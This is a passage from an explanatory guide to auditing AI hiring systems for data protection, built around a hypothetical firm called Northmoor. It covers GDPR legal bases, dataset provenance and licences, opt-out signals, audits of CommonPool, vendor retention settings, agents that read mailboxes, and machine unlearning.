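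Northmoor would have trouble using this reasoning for a CV that mentions a disability or a trade union, because applicants sent those CVs to it directly and it could have screened them before training. It would need one of the exceptions, such as explicit consent, or would have to remove those details.

### The dispute over consent

Many privacy advocates think regulators have conceded too much. In its October response to the draft, EPIC, a US advocacy group, argued that scraping the web to train AI is "nearly always" unlawful. It also objected that the draft leaves out data brokers, who may scrape first and find buyers later. The seller of Northmoor's profiles could be such a broker. Northmoor would still need its own legal ground for training on the profiles, but guidance for AI developers might come too late to affect how the broker collected the data.

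Douwe Korff's concerns go beyond consent. According to Lawgent's summary of his essay on the "(ab)use" of personal data to train AI models, he argues that the GDPR already strictly limits automated decisions by AI. He warns that proposals now under discussion would weaken people's rights to information, to object and to an effective remedy.

Developers mainly argue that they can't ask millions of strangers for permission, and the EDPB accepts that they can't. Critics can reply that developers chose how much data to collect, and could collect less or license what they need. Regulators respond that the GDPR does not rank its legal grounds and that legitimate interests are not a last resort. They add that developers must always prove that they comply, although practical difficulty may excuse them from sending individual notices.

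Developers have some reason to find that answer unsatisfying. In the draft, the EDPB admits that a scraper may not be able to tell exactly whose data it holds, and that it is "not obvious" how to meet the accountability principle in that case, but says that the controller must meet it anyway. The law blog Privacy World criticises this gap in *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026). In *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, the scraping company Zyte, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, objects mainly to the weight that the draft gives to opt-out files.

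Under current law, the regulators have the better argument about consent. If scraping always required consent, companies could never rely on legitimate interests for it, and Article 6 contains no such rule. The critics are more persuasive about the right to object, which is one of the main protections people have when a company does not ask them first. People cannot object to a company they have never heard of, and the opt-out lists that the EDPB suggests will mostly help those who already know about the scraping. The underlying disagreement is over whether safeguards that most people never see can make up for not asking them.

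### Whether the EU's data omnibus would change the answer

The EU is considering a GDPR amendment that explicitly addresses AI training. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the new Article 88bis would allow companies to process personal data for developing and operating AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Many companies already rely on that ground, but its use for training has been legally contested. The amendment is in the data part of the digital omnibus, which is separate from the AI Act changes already in force. Member states opposed the idea in April 2026 (Agence Europe, 2026), although the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had supported it on condition that it came with safeguards. On 21 October the Council adopted a negotiating position that includes the amendment.

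The privacy group noyb is much more critical of the text. Its response to the vote, *AI* (2026), argues that companies' interests would automatically outweigh people's rights whenever companies used data "in the context of AI". noyb's founder, Max Schrems, calls this a "digital expropriation". The Council added references to the right to object and to companies' duty to put safeguards in place, but noyb points out that both would apply anyway.

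If Article 88bis only confirms that legitimate interests are available, a company would still need an LIA that covers necessity and balance, and most of the tests above would stay the same. If it presumes that the company's interests prevail, the auditor would have less to check in the balancing test and would have to concentrate on objections and safeguards. On either reading, it would be much harder to argue that training requires consent. People could still object, and Northmoor still could not offer applicants a choice and then ignore their answer.

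None of this is law yet. Cornelißen reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October. An auditor should still report a failure if a company trained a model in 2026 on the basis of legitimate interests without an LIA.

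## Checking sources and licences

A company can have a valid legal basis for using personal data and still not know where a file came from, or whether the seller had the right to sell it. To find out, an auditor reads the records that came with the data and traces it back through each supplier, ideally to whoever created the material or holds the rights in it. If the records don't go back that far, the auditor can sometimes inspect the data itself for copyright notices, watermarks and other traces of its origin.

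### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record should accompany a dataset whenever it changes hands. For its licensed profiles, Northmoor would want something like this:

| Entry | A useful example | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The name and address of each website or partner | Look up a sample of profiles there |
| Collector | The company that first gathered the profiles | Ask that company to confirm it |
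| Date | 6 to 19 March 2023 | Compare with crawl logs or invoices |
| Licence | A signed copy that names both parties | Check that the licensor held the rights |
| Restrictions | "Internal analytics only, no resale" | Compare with the list of training runs |
| Transformations | The script that removed duplicates, with its version | Run the script again on the original file |
| File hash | A 64-character value for each version | Recalculate it from the file in use |

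A file hash is a short string that software calculates from a file's contents. If someone changes one letter in one profile, the hash is completely different. The auditor can therefore calculate the hash of the file in Northmoor's training folder and compare it with the one the seller recorded at delivery. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends recording hashes or digital signatures at several points in the supply chain, along with who handled the data, when and by what process.

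A matching hash proves that the file is unchanged, but not that it was obtained lawfully. An e-book from a shop and an identical copy from a pirate site have the same hash, yet the pirated copy can lead to an expensive legal claim, as it did in Bartz v. Anthropic. The other entries are only as reliable as the person who wrote them, because a seller could fill in every line without knowing where its data came from.

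### A shared format

Suppliers usually describe their data in their own words, which makes gaps hard to notice. The Data & Trust Alliance (2023), a non-profit consortium of large companies, proposed eight standards for the details that should accompany a dataset: its source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage. Each dataset also gets a unique identifier. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that 19 companies were behind the proposal, including IBM, Pfizer and Nielsen.

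According to the trade site CMS Critic, version 1.0.0 also covers the consent wording people saw when a company collected their data. This would let Northmoor's auditor read the wording without having to find the original collector.

It is harder to establish who uses the standards. The best-documented user is IBM, which tested them in its process for clearing datasets. CMS Critic reports that the test improved data quality and shortened the reviews, but the case study is IBM's own, and IBM helped to write the standards. Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat are founding sponsors of a committee that took over the work in 2025, according to OASIS Open's *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance's Data Provenance Standards* (2025), but sponsorship does not mean that they attach these records to their own data. According to OASIS Open's *Data Provenance (DPS) TC* (2026),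 the committee was still seeking comments on a first draft of its specification, dated 7 May 2026.

Bobbit, a Cisco engineer who co-chairs the committee, argues in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* that companies need to know who is responsible for their data, what has happened to it and how people are using it. A supplier can record the first two before a sale, but only the buyer can keep the record of use up to date.

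### Following Northmoor's profiles back

Northmoor's contract for the profiles contains a warranty, the seller's promise that it holds all the rights needed to supply the data. Suppose the file holds 50,000 profiles. The auditor asks for the contracts behind the warranty, and after some argument about trade secrets the seller produces two. The seller bought 30,000 profiles from a recruitment agency that allowed resale and took the other 20,000 from a dataset that a university group had published under a licence limited to non-commercial research. According to its paper, the group scraped those profiles from a job-networking site in 2021, when the site's terms prohibited scraping.

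The seller had no right under the research licence to sell those 20,000 profiles, so it had no such right to pass on to Northmoor. Whether "internal analytics" includes training a model no longer matters for these profiles, because the seller could not license either use. Even if the seller had asked for a wider licence, the university group might not have been able to grant one, because the site and the people who wrote the profiles may also hold rights in them.

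The warranty may let Northmoor recover its losses from the seller, up to any limit in the contract and if the seller can pay. It does not stop a rights holder from suing Northmoor or give Northmoor a legal ground for using anyone's personal data. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) similarly points out that deals between record labels and AI companies change the relationship between the companies that sign them, but do not by themselves establish where all the training data came from, settle other parties' claims or show that musicians agreed.

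A lawyer would have to decide whether the university group broke the site's terms or could rely on an exception for research. The auditor still needs to record the scraping, because it affects what the people in the profiles could have expected.

The agency's 30,000 profiles look better, but the agency is not the original source either. Its candidates presumably sent in their details to find work, so the auditor should pick some candidates and ask the agency what it told each of them about resale.

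The auditor would find that Northmoor has no valid licence for 20,000 of its 50,000 profiles. Northmoor could remove those profiles and retrain the ranking model if each profile is still labelled with its supplier. If engineers merged the two sets and dropped the labels, Northmoor might have to discard all 50,000. If the seller had refused to produce its contracts, the auditor should have reported the source as unknown, regardless of the warranty.

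### Licences on hosting sites

Engineers also download free datasets from hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, often to fine-tune a model, and many will rely on the licence shown on the page. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined how reliable those listed licences are. The researchers, from a volunteer group of the same name, worked with lawyers to trace the licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular fine-tuning collections.

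For each dataset, the researchers first gathered every licence reported on GitHub, Hugging Face, the research index Papers with Code and in the accompanying paper. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's own creators had attached to the data, ignoring any that covered only the accompanying code. Where they found several licences for the data, they applied the strictest conditions. An auditor could follow the same steps for any public dataset.

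The hosting sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The researchers reduced this to 31% by searching more thoroughly. They also reported that 66% of Hugging Face's licences were in the wrong category, but according to their table, about three-quarters of those mismatches were datasets for which Hugging Face listed no licence and the researchers found one.

Wrong labels matter more to an auditor than missing ones, because an engineer who sees no licence knows to ask. Hugging Face labelled 462 of the datasets as available for commercial use. The researchers agreed about 176 of them. They found that another 122 were restricted to non-commercial or academic use, and they could find no licence from the creators for the remaining 164. Contributors usually seem to have mistaken a licence for the code for a licence for the data.

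Some of the 122 depend on Mahari and colleagues' disputed choice to count OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence. The terms forbid customers from using answers from OpenAI's models to develop competing models, but it is unclear whether they bind someone who only downloads a dataset of those answers. The figures are also three years old, and the hosting sites may have corrected many of the labels since.

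Other developers have used the group's records to choose their data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, used the group's tools to select its fine-tuning datasets, keeping only those with an open licence, human-written text and original sources in the public domain. Northmoor's seller left out the check on original sources.

### Restrictions at the original source

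The same group later extended its audit to 3,916 text, speech and video datasets in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024). It traced each dataset to the websites or AI models its contents came from, and recorded those sources' terms as well as the dataset's own licence.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets whose own licence is non-commercial | 25% | 33% | 32% |
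| Share of all data under such a licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Share of all data with a restricted source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Share of all data where a source is restricted but the dataset's licence is permissive or missing | 79% | 55% | 65% |

An engineer who checked only the dataset's licence would therefore have missed a restriction on most of the data, partly because developers repeatedly repackage datasets and attach new licences without carrying over the old conditions. About 70% of the hours of speech and video come from YouTube, whose terms prohibit outsiders from crawling it. This prohibition applies even to videos that creators upload under a permissive licence.

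The third row of the table overstates how much material is restricted, because a whole dataset is counted as restricted if any one of its sources is. For text, the restriction is often a ban on building competing models, which would not affect most companies. Longpre and colleagues also leave open whether the terms are enforceable. The figures are good evidence that a dataset's licence is incomplete, but much weaker evidence that using the data is unlawful.

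### Opt-out signals

Owners can also object to scraping or training directly, through at least six kinds of signal:

| Signal | Who sets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site to avoid | The site's operator | Names crawlers, not uses |
| ai.txt, a similar file for AI training, proposed by the company Spawning | The site's operator | A crawler has to look for it |
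| Metadata stored inside an image file | The photographer, or the camera's settings | Websites often strip it out |
| A copyright notice in a caption or image | The creator or publisher | Claims ownership but may not mention training |
| A watermark over the image | The creator or picture agency | Software often fails to recognise it |
| A machine-readable licence | The creator or the site's operator | Few people have adopted one yet |

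The newer licences are meant to do more than allow or refuse use. Really Simple Licensing, a format launched in 2025, lets a website set conditions such as a fee, and Humans Commons offers creators licences written with AI in mind. Terms of service can make even finer distinctions, but they are written in ordinary prose that most crawlers do not read.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) documented how quickly websites began to restrict crawling. The study used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to follow the robots.txt files and terms of 14,000 websites from 2016 to April 2024. The sites were sources for C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three popular collections of training text. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text came from sites whose robots.txt fully blocked at least one of the crawlers studied. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the roughly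 4,000 largest sources, it rose in a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%.

Terms of service were much stricter, restricting 45% to 55% of the text. Some sites prohibited crawling in their terms but had no robots.txt, while others did the reverse. On 4.5% of the websites, operators mistakenly used robots.txt to block crawler names that Anthropic did not recognise as its own, such as "anthropic-ai", but not ClaudeBot, the crawler Anthropic documents.

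### Consent signals in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool is the training set that has been inspected in the most detail for these signals and for personal data. It is a public list of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions taken from archived web pages. Its curators released it in 2023 for research, but its licence also allows commercial use. The licence covers only the list. Users have to download the images from the original websites, and the curators have no rights in the images to license.

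In *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (November 2025), Lee, Hong and colleagues looked for copyright claims in a version of CommonPool one hundredth the size of the whole. They kept only entries with English captions, and could still download the images for 47.7 million of them. They searched the captions for notices such as "©", used text-recognition software to find notices inside the images, and checked whether the copyright field in each image's metadata was empty.

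They found a claim of some kind on 1.22 million images, or 2.55%. The full collection is a hundred times larger, so they estimated 122 million. As a check, they repeated the count on a version a tenth the size and got 2.56%. That version is part of the larger one, so the match is weaker evidence than a separate sample would give, but with samples this big the main uncertainty is about what was counted. The estimate excludes images with captions in other languages, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the metadata field, which they counted if it contained anything at all. Some photographers may have used that field to grant permission.

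The three kinds of claim hardly ever occurred together. In the smaller version, 123,096 images had at least one, and the counts imply that fewer than 750 had more than one. This is because photographers can set their cameras to fill in the metadata automatically, while publishers write the captions and picture agencies add marks to the image. An auditor who searched only the captions would have found fewer than one in ten of the images with a claim.

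Watermarks were more common and harder to find. Lee and colleagues examined 955 random images by eye and found watermarks on 106 (11%, 95% confidence interval 9% to 13%). At that rate, more than a billion images in the full collection would have one. The best of the four detection programs they tried missed about 40% of the watermarked images, and half the images it flagged had no watermark. A program that was 97% accurate on a standard test did even worse on these images. If a supplier says that it removed watermarked images automatically, the auditor should check a random sample of the remaining images by eye.

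The researchers also read the terms of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images. About 60% of the images from these 50 came from domains that prohibit scraping. The 50 domains supplied only about 45% of the English sample, so roughly a quarter of the sample is known to come from domains that prohibit scraping. The terms of the other domains are unknown. Many images sit on storage services such as Amazon's, whose terms reveal little about what the owner of the original page wanted. CommonPool does not list the original pages, so nobody can look up their terms.

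### Personal data in the same collection

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched a random 0.1% sample of CommonPool (12.8 million entries) for personal information. They used software to flag possible names, identity numbers and documents, then checked the flagged entries by hand because many were false alarms. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, some of them children's.

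Their count of CVs is the most relevant to a hiring tool. They searched for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" and found 3,770 entries, of which they could still download 3,634 images. Removing illegible pages, obvious fakes and images of other things left 805. They searched for each person online and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as job title, city and university. This confirmed that 168 of the CVs belonged to real people.

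Multiplying by 1,000 gives 168,000 for the whole collection. The sample count of 168 could have been somewhat higher or lower by chance, and the usual error for such a count is about its square root, here 13. Hong and colleagues widened the margin to 32 because they were making several estimates and wanted 95% confidence in all of them together. That gives a range of 136,000 to 200,000, and they report the lower end as "at least 136,000". The true number is probably higher, since the search would miss a CV without the expected words, and a real person may have no public profile.

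Many of the CVs included home or work addresses, and some gave details of other people, such as referees' phone numbers and children's dates of birth. Most were on image-hosting sites, where it is often impossible to tell who uploaded them. If Northmoor's seller had used a collection like this, "public sources" would have been accurate but would not have shown that any of the CVs' owners had chosen to publish them there.

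The study also tested a safeguard in CommonPool's download tool, which by default blurs any face that the curators' software detected. The researchers ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images, checked the results by eye, and found 854 images with human faces where the curators' software had detected none. Scaling this up in the same way gives 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces. Most of those faces were very small, so many of the people would be hard to recognise. But an auditor who read only the dataset's documentation would have known that the tool blurs faces without knowing how often it misses them.

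### What a signal contained on the day

A robots.txt file shows only a site's current crawling rules, so a block on AI crawlers that an auditor finds today may have been added last week. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, four years before OpenAI introduced its GPTBot crawler, so a ban on GPTBot cannot show that anyone ignored the site owner's wishes when collecting C4. A site that allows crawling today may also have prohibited it in 2019.

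This happened with CommonPool, which is based on pages archived by Common Crawl, a non-profit whose crawler obeys robots.txt. Yet Lee and colleagues found 353,000 CommonPool images on sites whose robots.txt now mentions that crawler, and in 89% of those cases the file blocks it completely. (They describe the 353,000 as robots.txt files, but they retrieved only about 81,000 files, so it must be a count of images.) They think the sites probably added the block after Common Crawl's visit.

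The later refusals still matter because everyone who downloads CommonPool collects the images again. When Hong and colleagues downloaded it in April 2025, 21% of the addresses failed, about a fifth of them because the website refused the request. Some of the refused images opened normally in a browser, which suggests that the sites were blocking the download tool. The tool also did not check robots.txt, although it followed restrictions attached to individual images. A company that downloads the collection in 2026 should therefore check the signals in place that year, even though the original crawl took place earlier.

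The best evidence is a copy of the robots.txt file and terms that the crawler saved when it collected the page. Without one, an auditor can try the Wayback Machine, but its coverage is patchy. Hong and colleagues found archived records for only 70 of the 168 CV addresses.

### Whose wishes robots.txt expresses

Some people object that auditors should not treat robots.txt as a statement of consent. Engineers devised it in the 1990s to keep crawlers from overloading websites or getting lost in endless pages. Its rules apply to named crawlers and folders, so an operator who wants to allow search engines but refuse AI training must list every AI crawler by name. The operator is also often not the person whose work or personal data is collected. A photographer whose picture is on Pinterest cannot edit Pinterest's robots.txt, and neither can the people in the picture.

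Website operators now use robots.txt to refuse AI training, whatever its original purpose. Restrictions rose sharply just after OpenAI and Google introduced named AI crawlers in 2023. In Lee and colleagues' sample, robots.txt files that mentioned GPTBot blocked it completely for 93% of the images, while files that mentioned Google's image-search crawler never blocked it completely. Concern about server load is unlikely to explain this difference.

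A robots.txt block is good evidence that the website's operator refused permission, and a company that ignored it should have to explain why. But the absence of a block does not show that the operator agreed, let alone the photographer or the people in the picture, so the auditor has to check their permission separately. The legal effect of robots.txt also varies. Longpre and colleagues describe it as unenforceable, but Lee and colleagues report that it is enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research.

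### Closed training sets

All these inspections covered datasets that anyone can download. Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot count the CVs or watermarks in it. Lee and colleagues suggest that CommonPool offers some insight into commercial datasets. This is plausible because CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, an earlier collection that the developers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney used. But a company may have filtered its data more carefully or added worse sources, and auditors cannot tell which from the CommonPool percentages.

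Northmoor's auditor may find that the EU training-data summary for the vendor's language model lists the main websites, but not the licence or date for each page. The auditor could instead search the web for pages that support the model's answers. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on provenance in language models, notes that this may be impossible when the source is proprietary. Even a good match would show only that the information was available on that page, since the model could have learned it somewhere else. Unless the vendor opens its source records to Northmoor or an independent assessor, the auditor should report that nobody has checked them.

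## Checking how data is used after collection

Northmoor's licence lets it use the profiles only for "internal analytics", and its applicants sent in CVs to apply for a particular job. Compliance with those limits depends on controls at Northmoor and its vendor. An auditor tests these controls by comparing the policy or contract with a log, a configuration export (a copy of the settings taken directly from the system) or a seeded test record, such as an invented CV that the auditor plants in one place and later looks for in others.

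### Purpose labels

A purpose label is a tag that lists the permitted uses of a file or database column. The data pipeline, meaning the programs that move data from storage into training, reads the label and blocks jobs with any other purpose. Northmoor's policy might require the label "recruitment only" on every new CV. The auditor could test the pipeline by putting this label on twenty invented CVs and asking an engineer to start a trial training run on their folder. The pipeline should stop the run or leave out those CVs.

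The auditor should then copy the invented CVs into a spreadsheet and repeat the test, because copied data often loses its labels. The pipeline may also rely on engineers to declare each job's purpose. If someone enters "recruitment" for a job that produces a new model, the label won't stop the job, so the auditor should compare the declared purposes with what the jobs produced. If the log shows no refusals in a year, someone may have set the rule to warn engineers instead of stopping them.

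### Customer separation and retrieval

A supplier with many customers usually promises to keep their data apart. The auditor can open two test accounts, upload a CV with an invented employer to one, and search for that employer from the other. This checks whether data is kept apart in storage and search, but not in training. Most of the recruitment providers in the ICO's audits had built one model from all their customers' data, which separate databases don't prevent, so the auditor also needs the list of files used in each training run.

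A similar problem arises when a chatbot searches a company's internal documents. The search software often builds its index through an account that can open every file, so it has to check the user's permissions for each question. An auditor could log in as a warehouse supervisor and ask about information found only in a restricted HR file. Even if the answer reveals nothing, the software may have put the passage into the prompt, and a differently worded question might bring it out. The retrieval log shows which passages the software fetched. The auditor should also withdraw a user's access to a file and repeat the question over the next day, since the index may be slow to pick up the change.

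### Redaction and retention

Northmoor could reduce the personal data it sends to its vendor by replacing names, phone numbers and email addresses with codes in each prompt before sending it. The design document describes this filter but not what it misses. Suppose the auditor runs 200 invented CVs through it, each with five such details, and finds 12 of the 1,000 details still in the prompts. At that rate, a month with 6,500 similar CVs would let through about 390 details. The misses probably wouldn't be random, because a filter that catches "John Smith" may overlook a surname that is also an ordinary word. The invented CVs should therefore include unusual names and oddly spaced phone numbers.

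Auditors need to test logs separately because software often records a failed request in full. An auditor can submit an invented CV in a corrupted file, then search the error logs for the name on the CV.

Suppose Northmoor's retention schedule requires it to delete prompts and answers after 90 days. The quickest check is to sort each store by date and look at the oldest entry. If it dates from 2024 and nobody can give a reason for keeping it, the control has failed, whatever the deletion script's log shows. The auditor can also create a CV, delete it, and look for it in the search index and in a restored backup, since restoring a backup can bring back deleted records.

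### What a vendor's terms allow

When data goes to an outside model, the vendor's terms set the defaults and the customer's settings can change them. The ICO expects a contract to include the agreed controls and settings for the AI system, which gives the auditor something definite to compare with the live account. The terms that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models show how much can vary within one vendor:

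| Use of Claude | Does Anthropic train on it? | How long does Anthropic keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| API (access for a customer's own software), standard terms | Not by default | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| API, zero data retention | Not by default | Not after it returns the answer, for eligible models and features |
| Business chat that a user rates | It may | Up to 5 years |
| Consumer chat, if the user allows training | Yes | Up to 5 years |

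The third row is easy to miss. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a business user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down sends the company the entire conversation. Anthropic first separates it from the user's and customer's identifiers, but this doesn't remove an applicant's name from the text. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can turn the rating buttons off. An auditor should check that setting in the live account, because a contract that rules out training "by default" would read the same whether the buttons were on or off.

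Anthropic's two accounts of how long it stores API data are difficult to reconcile. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic commits to deleting API prompts and answers within 30 days, unless the law, its usage policy, a separate agreement or a feature under the customer's control requires longer. According to its *API and data retention*, it retains no conversation content by default, except with its most capable models. A customer that depends on the stricter version should get it in writing. Anthropic also keeps transcripts of certain sessions on employees' own machines for six years, unless the organisation has set its own limit.

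Different terms apply if a recruiter pastes a CV into a personal account. Under its October 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic may train on chats if the user allows it, and may use chats flagged for safety review to train the models that its safety team uses. The recruiter decides whether to allow training, although the data belongs to an applicant whom nobody has asked. If the recruiter later deletes the chat, Anthropic removes it from its back-end storage within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my data?*, but this does not undo any training already done on it.

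The data processor can also depend on where a customer buys the model. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company is the processor, so the auditor needs Amazon's or Google's terms instead of the model developer's.

### Northmoor's contract, settings and traffic

Suppose that Northmoor's vendor has the same terms as Anthropic, and that in February 2026 Northmoor signed up for zero data retention, which means the vendor does not store prompts or answers after returning the answer. The contract also makes the vendor a processor and bars it from training models on Northmoor's data. Relying on the contract, Northmoor wrote in its impact assessment that its supplier keeps no CVs. An auditor who read only these documents would find nothing wrong.

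The auditor then exports the account settings. Northmoor's account has two workspaces, which are separate areas with their own settings, and on 16 June an engineer turned on 30-day retention in one of them to try a newer model. Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models since 9 June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, because some kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests. To make the change, the engineer had to accept new terms in a dialog box, which in effect changed Northmoor's contract, possibly without its lawyers being told.

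Finally, the auditor looks at the traffic. Northmoor sends its requests through a gateway, a server that logs the time, workspace, model and feature used for each one. The log for September shows four routes:

| Route | CVs | What the vendor stores | Which evidence reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, main workspace | 4,100 | Nothing after the answer | Traffic log and terms |
| Newer model, second workspace | 900 | Prompts and answers for 30 days | Settings export |
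| Overnight batches, main workspace | 1,200 | Prompts and answers for 29 days | Traffic log |
| Uploaded files, main workspace | 300 | Files until someone deletes them or they expire | Traffic log |

The vendor therefore stored 2,400 of the 6,500 CVs, or 37%. The settings export would have revealed only 900 of them, because the main workspace still showed zero retention. The other 1,500 went through features that must store data to work. Anthropic warns customers with zero retention not to rely on the API to block such features, so a request can succeed even though the arrangement does not cover it. For accounts set up to handle US health data, the API blocks ineligible features and returns an error. Northmoor could build a similar block into its own gateway.

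The vendor has kept to its terms, so the auditor's finding is against Northmoor. Northmoor's impact assessment is wrong, and so is its privacy notice if it tells applicants the same thing. Northmoor could stop using the storage features or, if it can justify 30 days' storage, keep them and correct the documents. Either way, somebody has to delete the 300 files or set them to expire.

The gateway log may be incomplete, because prompts typed into Anthropic's web console would not pass through Northmoor's gateway. Zero retention does not cover those prompts either. The auditor can compare the number of requests in the log with the number on the vendor's usage report. If the report shows 7,000 requests and the log shows 6,500, somebody is sending requests outside the gateway.

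The settings can also change after the audit. Newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool fall outside zero retention by default, so a routine software update could lead to data being stored even if the contract stays the same. An auditor should therefore ask for the history of changes as well as the current settings. The Cloud Security Alliance expects auditors to ask how a customer maintains assurance when its provider updates a model, and to confirm that the customer does not rely solely on the provider's audits.

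All this evidence concerns what Northmoor sent and how long the vendor stored it. Northmoor cannot inspect the vendor's training files, so it has to rely on the contract, and perhaps an outside assessor's report, to show that the vendor did not train on the stored CVs. A seeded CV would reveal training only if a later model reproduced it, and most models would not reproduce a single CV even if they had trained on it.

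### Agents that read other people's messages

An AI agent carries out tasks with limited supervision, such as reading a recruiter's email and booking interviews. An agent doing this may have access to the whole mailbox, including messages from referees, rejected applicants and the recruiter's family. These people have not agreed to the agent's terms and probably don't know it exists.

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that several global technology companies had planned to train their models on data from private messages, obtained through agents and similar tools. After extensive talks, the companies committed not to do so. The regulator considers such training a serious intrusion into the private lives of users and non-users, and a breach of the GDPR. It also told the companies not to train on special category data, such as health records from a connected app,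 unless they fully comply with the law. Several have made commitments on this too, but talks are continuing.

The regulator did not name the companies or publish their commitments, but it promised to make sure the companies keep them. That will require more than a revised privacy notice. An auditor of one of these companies would want to see the rule that keeps message contents out of training and test it with seeded emails. A message that the agent quotes in its answer is a difficult case. Anthropic, for example, leaves raw content from connected services out of the feedback data it may train on, but may include material that someone copies directly into the conversation. This wording leaves it unclear whether a quotation in the model's answer counts as copied.

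The commitments also cover only training, so the agent can still read a referee's email to do its task. The recruiter's employer needs a legal ground for that. The regulator reminds people that they can opt out of training, but a referee has no account with the agent's provider.

Northmoor's auditor could test an agent by connecting it to a trial mailbox. The auditor sends the mailbox an email from an outside address, in which an invented referee mentions a knee operation on 14 March, then asks the agent to find a free hour for an interview in June. The operation is irrelevant to the task, so it should not appear in the agent's long-term memory. The law firm Wiggin quotes the ICO's concern that agents may retain information "just because it might be useful in the future". The regulator also noted that agents can infer and generate new personal information, according to another law firm's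 summary, Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. The auditor should therefore search for more than the word "knee", since a memory entry such as "unwell in spring" would still be health data.

The UK regulator, the ICO, has opened a call for evidence from companies on AI agents, which runs from 8 October to 20 November 2026. It covers data security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation, and lawful processing. The 37-page document creates no binding rules but will inform a statutory code of practice, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

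A second article by Rijo (2026), *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, reports that the regulator made 30 requests for evidence. Eight concern transparency, and only three concern fairness and purpose limitation. The regulator asks about logs that identify the agent behind each action and reveal any tampering, and about audit trails that show whose data an agent used. It also asks for real examples of companies' assessments of whether a new purpose was compatible with the original one. An auditor could already ask for all of these, but few companies are likely to have them all.

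An audit log that includes the text of every message an agent has read would be a second copy of the mailbox, and if the log can't be altered, it would be hard to delete a person's data from it. A company could instead log each message's identifier, the time and the agent's action, and leave the text in the mailbox, where an auditor could look up a sample of messages. After someone deletes a message, the log would still show that the agent opened it, but the auditor could no longer check what it said.

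### Removing data from a trained model

If an applicant withdraws consent after Northmoor has trained a model on their CV, Northmoor can delete the CV from its training files, but this doesn't change the existing model. According to Heaton (2026) in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, the UK regulator accepts that removing a person's details from a trained model is an open problem.

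It also has a practical concern, reported by Poireault, that people can increasingly extract training data from models, possibly including email signatures and passwords. A leaked diagnosis is harder to remedy than a leaked password because the patient cannot change it.

The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the person's data. (The FTC's deletion orders left companies with little choice, since they had to give up the old models.) An auditor can accept retraining as proof of deletion if the new training files don't contain the CV, their hashes match those in the training log, and nobody still uses the old model. But if engineers start from the old model's parameters to save time, they carry over whatever it learned from the CV. Training the new model on the old one's rankings can have the same effect indirectly.

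Companies can reduce the computation needed for retraining by dividing their data before they train a model. Northmoor could split its 20,000 CVs into twenty groups of 1,000, train a small model on each group and average their scores. When an applicant withdrew, it would retrain only the model that had used their CV. The combined model might be less accurate, because each small model learns from far fewer CVs. This approach is also far less practical for a large language model, which developers need to train on all the text together.

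If a model is too expensive to retrain, the simplest alternative is an output filter, which blocks answers containing the person's details. The auditor can test the filter with nicknames, misspellings and other languages. But the filter doesn't change the model's parameters, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filter. The company may also have to keep the person's name on a list to block it.

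Machine unlearning changes the parameters themselves, so that the model behaves as if it had not seen the data. Many methods rely on the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. Training normally lowers the loss. A simple unlearning method raises it for the text to be removed while keeping it low for everything else, by minimising:

loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to remove

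The number λ (lambda) sets the balance between removing the unwanted text and preserving the model's other abilities. If λ is too small, the model can still reproduce the text, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at unrelated tasks. Ideally, the result would match a model retrained without the data, but engineers usually can't make that comparison because they would use the retrained model if they had it.

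A high loss shows that the model has become bad at producing the text, but its parameters may still contain the information. Researchers have recovered some supposedly unlearned material by briefly fine-tuning models on related text, and some by rounding the parameters to fewer digits, which companies routinely do to make models cheaper to run. Rounding adds no information, so whatever came back must still have been in the parameters. Unlearning methods differ, so these results do not show that unlearning always fails. But they are a good reason not to treat a model's failure to produce information about a person as proof that the information was deleted.

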